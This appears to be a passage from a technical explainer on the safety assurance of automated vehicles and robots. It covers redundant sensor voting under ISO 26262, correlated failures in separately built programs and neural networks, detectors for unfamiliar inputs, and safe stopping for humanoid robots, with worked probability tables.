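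According to the framework, the two results differ because of how the standard sets ASILs. ISO's table contains a fixed but unstated level of acceptable risk and applies it to each hazard, however many there are. BMW's target comes from an explicit total that all the hazards share. Under the framework's proposal, each ASIL would be linked to a range of failure probabilities, as the IEC does for SILs. Until then, a project has to use both ASIL B for the development methods and 5×10⁻⁷ for the whole system's probability of not reacting.

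### Three sensors and a vote

By the framework's estimate, demonstrating 5×10⁻⁷ on the complete car would take about 2 million blocked lanes without a failure. Neither road driving nor a test track could supply that many. At 99% confidence, it would take about 9 million.

The proposed design uses three channels, one with a camera, one with a radar and one with a lidar. Each channel has its own neural network, trained on separate data, to track the objects ahead. A simple program in each channel requests emergency braking when an object comes too close, and the car brakes if at least two channels request it. A separate channel handles ordinary, comfortable driving. The safety claim does not depend on this channel, because the emergency channels can override it.

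The distance check in each channel is a conventional checker, but its input comes from a network. The framework assumes that the distance checks and the voter work exactly as specified, because they are simple, and treats the learned trackers as the main source of uncertainty.

A separate example shows what voting could gain. Three sensors watch for pedestrians in 1,000 representative encounters and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The framework estimates each sensor's miss probability cautiously, as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors fail independently, then

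probability that at least two miss = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1×10⁻⁵

Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, so testing the sensors separately needs about a hundredth of the data. The voting rule also matters:

| Sensors that must detect the pedestrian | Probability that the car fails to brake | Effect of one sensor's false detection |
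|---|---|---|
| Any one | 6×10⁻⁹ | The car brakes for nothing |
| Any two | 1.1×10⁻⁵ | None |
| All three | 6×10⁻³ | None |

Two out of three is a compromise, since a single sensor can neither cause an emergency stop nor prevent one.

The result of 1.1×10⁻⁵ is still 22 times the 5×10⁻⁷ target for the blocked lane. If the same assumptions held for that case, three channels that each handled about 2,450 blocked lanes without a miss would meet the target, and that amount of testing would be practical.

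The saving comes entirely from assuming independence, which the reduced data cannot confirm, so other evidence is needed. Even if no two sensors missed at once in any of the 1,000 encounters, the true probability of a double miss could still be as high as 4.6×10⁻³ at 99% confidence, about 400 times the calculated figure.

### Scenes that are hard for every sensor

Using different kinds of sensor removes some shared causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. It also identifies faults that using different sensors does not protect against. A calibration error can shift the sensors' measurements relative to each other while each sensor appears healthy, and a software fault can delay or corrupt data before the system combines it.

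The scene can also cause radar and lidar software to fail together. According to the BMW framework, both sometimes have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background. This is a problem for the blocked-lane design, whose purpose is to detect a stationary vehicle.

The next table shows how much such cases could matter. Each of three sensors misses 0.2% of objects overall, so every row would give the same results if engineers tested the sensors one at a time:

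| Where the misses occur | Probability that at least two sensors miss |
|---|---|
| Independently, in any scene | 1.2×10⁻⁵ |
| Only in the hardest 10% of scenes, where each sensor misses 2% | 1.2×10⁻⁴ |
| Only in the hardest 2%, where each misses 10% | 5.6×10⁻⁴ |
| Only in the hardest 0.2%, where each misses everything | 2×10⁻³ |

As in Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel case, the sensors in the middle two rows still fail independently within the hard scenes, but the result is 10 times worse in one row and nearly 50 times worse in the other.

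The framework models possible dependence between sensors rather than simply assuming independence. Its engineers list conditions that could affect each sensor, such as the stopped vehicle's angle and the BMW's own speed, and vary them in designed experiments on a test track. They then build a statistical model in which a condition can affect several sensors at once. A condition that affects more than one sensor should stay in the model even if its influence is weak. For hazards involving stationary objects, the engineers measure each sensor on stationary objects only.

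In the framework's simulation of the blocked lane, this model estimated 1.1×10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour from this hazard alone, more than seven times the example's rate for human drivers. The main cause was the BMW's own speed. At higher speeds, all three sensors detected the stopped vehicle later, and the car needed more distance to brake. Multiplying three separate miss rates would have left out this shared effect of speed.

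The framework's remedy was to limit how much faster the BMW may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes, because the fleet data showed that congestion there causes these obstructions. This limit makes detection easier for every sensor. Improving only one sensor would have helped less, since two of the three must detect the vehicle in time.

The method can only include shared causes that someone has identified. For hardware, engineers allow for the rest with the common cause factor β. Similar models exist for other components, but according to the framework, their parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures. This is the main weakness in the case for 5×10⁻⁷, because an unknown condition that made two sensors fail in one encounter out of a million would by itself bring the probability to twice the permitted value.

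### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence is the 1986 experiment mentioned earlier, which Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 conventional programs that decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

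Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests that followed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Similar training at one university does not explain this, because the shared faults Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The comparisons are mathematically equivalent but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, overlooked one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake.

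The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, most of them written by people with less than a year's professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI systems as the programmers. They obtained 48 acceptable programs in three languages from several companies' models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

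Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of the possible groups had none. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) also found a partial benefit. Groups of three and five AI-written programs achieved 43% and 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures had been independent. The figure was below 30% when one model wrote every program in a group.

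None of these programs interprets camera images, so the ratios do not apply to a car, but the explanation might. A dark figure against a dark background is hard to recognise largely regardless of who built the network.

### Networks trained separately

Direct measurements on neural networks suggest the same, though they are less extensive. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same small photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes. The errors of two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. This supports using different designs, but the models learned from only 2,000 images and the team did not try to make them accurate. A well-trained network may err mainly on difficult images, where other networks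 are likely to fail too.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) warns against assuming independence, even between networks that use different sources of data. Its experiments did not include the combination of camera, lidar and radar, which should be more diverse.

Even a weak correlation matters when errors are rare. If two sensors each miss a fraction p of objects and their misses have correlation ρ, then

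probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two channels each miss 0.2% of objects and their errors are uncorrelated, both miss 4×10⁻⁶ of objects. A correlation of 0.1 raises that about 50-fold, to 2×10⁻⁴. To meet the blocked-lane target with three channels that each miss one vehicle in 10,000, engineers would have to keep the correlation between the channels' errors to a few thousandths. Li and colleagues tested their image models on 500 images each, far too few to measure such a small correlation between rare errors.

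Voting among learned channels is therefore likely to make a system safer, and giving the channels different sensors is a good way to do it. But nobody can work out how much safer the system is by multiplying the channels' error rates.

### Why the channels keep their ASIL

According to the BMW framework, three channels with a vote do not qualify for lower ASILs under ISO 26262's decomposition rule, because each element must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself.

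In the blocked-lane design, that requirement is to avoid colliding with the stopped vehicle. A camera channel that occasionally misses such a vehicle does not fully satisfy the requirement, and neither do the other two channels. All three therefore stay at ASIL B. Morikawa and Matsubara reached a similar conclusion about redundant learned components in 2020, because they knew of no accepted way to lower the ASIL except decomposition.

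The framework's objection to the strict condition is that the vote already prevents a hardware or software fault in one channel from determining what the car does, so a lower ASIL could be enough for each channel. Its proposed alternative is a numerical analysis of how software faults and missed detections combine. Standards committees would first have to agree on the assumptions behind that analysis.

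If a software fault silently disables the best sensor in the pedestrian example, both remaining sensors must detect the pedestrian. The probability of failure then rises more than 450-fold, from 1.1×10⁻⁵ to about 5×10⁻³. This increase is a reason for ISO's caution. But if the fault affects only one encounter in 500, the overall probability of failure roughly doubles. Each channel's software can therefore be much less reliable than the complete system has to be, which supports the framework's objection.

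The obstacle is that nobody knows whether developing to ASIL A, or even ASIL B, keeps such faults below one encounter in 500. The analysis would also have to cover faults in any software that all three channels share.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A learned component can also hand over to something simpler when it meets an input unlike its training data. SafeML is a family of statistical methods for recognising such inputs while the system runs. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a network that reads speed limit signs in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follows one with a human driver.

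For each new image, SafeML measures how far the pixel values are from those of the training images. It then estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large. If that probability is 1% or less for red, green or blue, SafeML marks the network's reading of the sign as unreliable, and the vehicle stops relying on it and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. The system also considers the distance between vehicles, their speed and the quality of the sensors when deciding whether to slow down.

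If the statistics are accurate, the 1% threshold means that SafeML will wrongly flag about 1% of familiar images for each colour, or between 1% and 3% overall. A vehicle that passes one sign a minute would leave its normal mode needlessly every 30 to 100 minutes. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but let more unfamiliar images through. Developers have to measure separately how many unfamiliar images SafeML misses, because the threshold alone does not determine that number.

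An unfamiliar image is also not the same as a wrong answer. Suppose that 5% of signs are unfamiliar and the network misreads 20% of those, along with 0.5% of familiar signs:

| | No detector | Detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar and 2% of familiar signs | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread signs that the vehicle relies on | 1.5% | 0.57% | 0.48% |
| Signs that the detector flags | 0% | 6.4% | 5% |

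The detector removes more than half of the dangerous misreadings. A perfect detector would remove few more, because most of the remaining errors are on signs that look ordinary. A safety case can use such a detector to support a claim that the network works within its operating domain, but the case still needs the network's measured error rate inside that domain.

The National Academies add that unfamiliar-input detectors rely on the training data already varying in all the ways that matter, an assumption nobody can check before the system enters service. If every training image showed signs in daylight, for example, developers might never find out which differences between night images the detector should respond to.

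### When stopping is the hazard

A fallback needs a safe state that the system can still reach after a failure. For valve Y, the pressure relief valve in the earlier examples, that state is open. BMW's car prompts the driver to take over and, if the driver does not respond, stops in its lane. Under the framework, frequent stops of this kind are themselves a safety risk, so it describes a team that analyses every such stop across the fleet, around the clock.

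One cause can disable both the normal function and the fallback. In another of the framework's examples, a car detects that its steering control has failed and tries to brake to a stop. If a slippery road caused the steering failure, the brakes will be less effective too.

Walking robots have a more basic problem, which Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied at Siemens in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Industrial machines usually become safe when a switch cuts their power, but a walking robot that loses power falls over and may land on someone. Its safe state is standing still, which requires power, working sensors and software that keeps it balanced.

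The team compared its robot's stop function with a standard Siemens emergency stop circuit:

| Task | Standard machine | Dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the demand | Emergency stop button and input | 9×10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain or emergency stop button |
| Decide to stop | Safety computer | 5×10⁻⁹ | Safety computer |
| Stop safely | Two switches that cut the power | 1.5×10⁻⁹ | Wireless command and balancing software, with no established failure rate |
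| **Total** | | **About 7×10⁻⁹** | **Unknown** |

For the first two tasks, the robot can use certified parts like those of the standard machine, but it has no equivalent to the power switches for the last task. Suppose people trigger a stop once an hour and the robot falls on one stop in 1,000. It would fall about 10⁻³ times per hour, more than 100,000 times the failure rate of the standard circuit. Making the circuit ten times more reliable would not noticeably reduce that risk.

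Stopping a legged robot more abruptly can increase the danger by throwing it too far off balance to recover. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still.

Ding and colleagues interrupted the robot's wireless connection 12 times, using four methods, and each time the robot reached a stable standing position within 1.3 seconds. This shows that the fallback can work, but 12 successes are compatible, at 99% confidence, with a fall on nearly a third of stops. Until better evidence exists, the team recommends limiting the robot's walking speed and the number of stops, and physically protecting people in case the robot falls.
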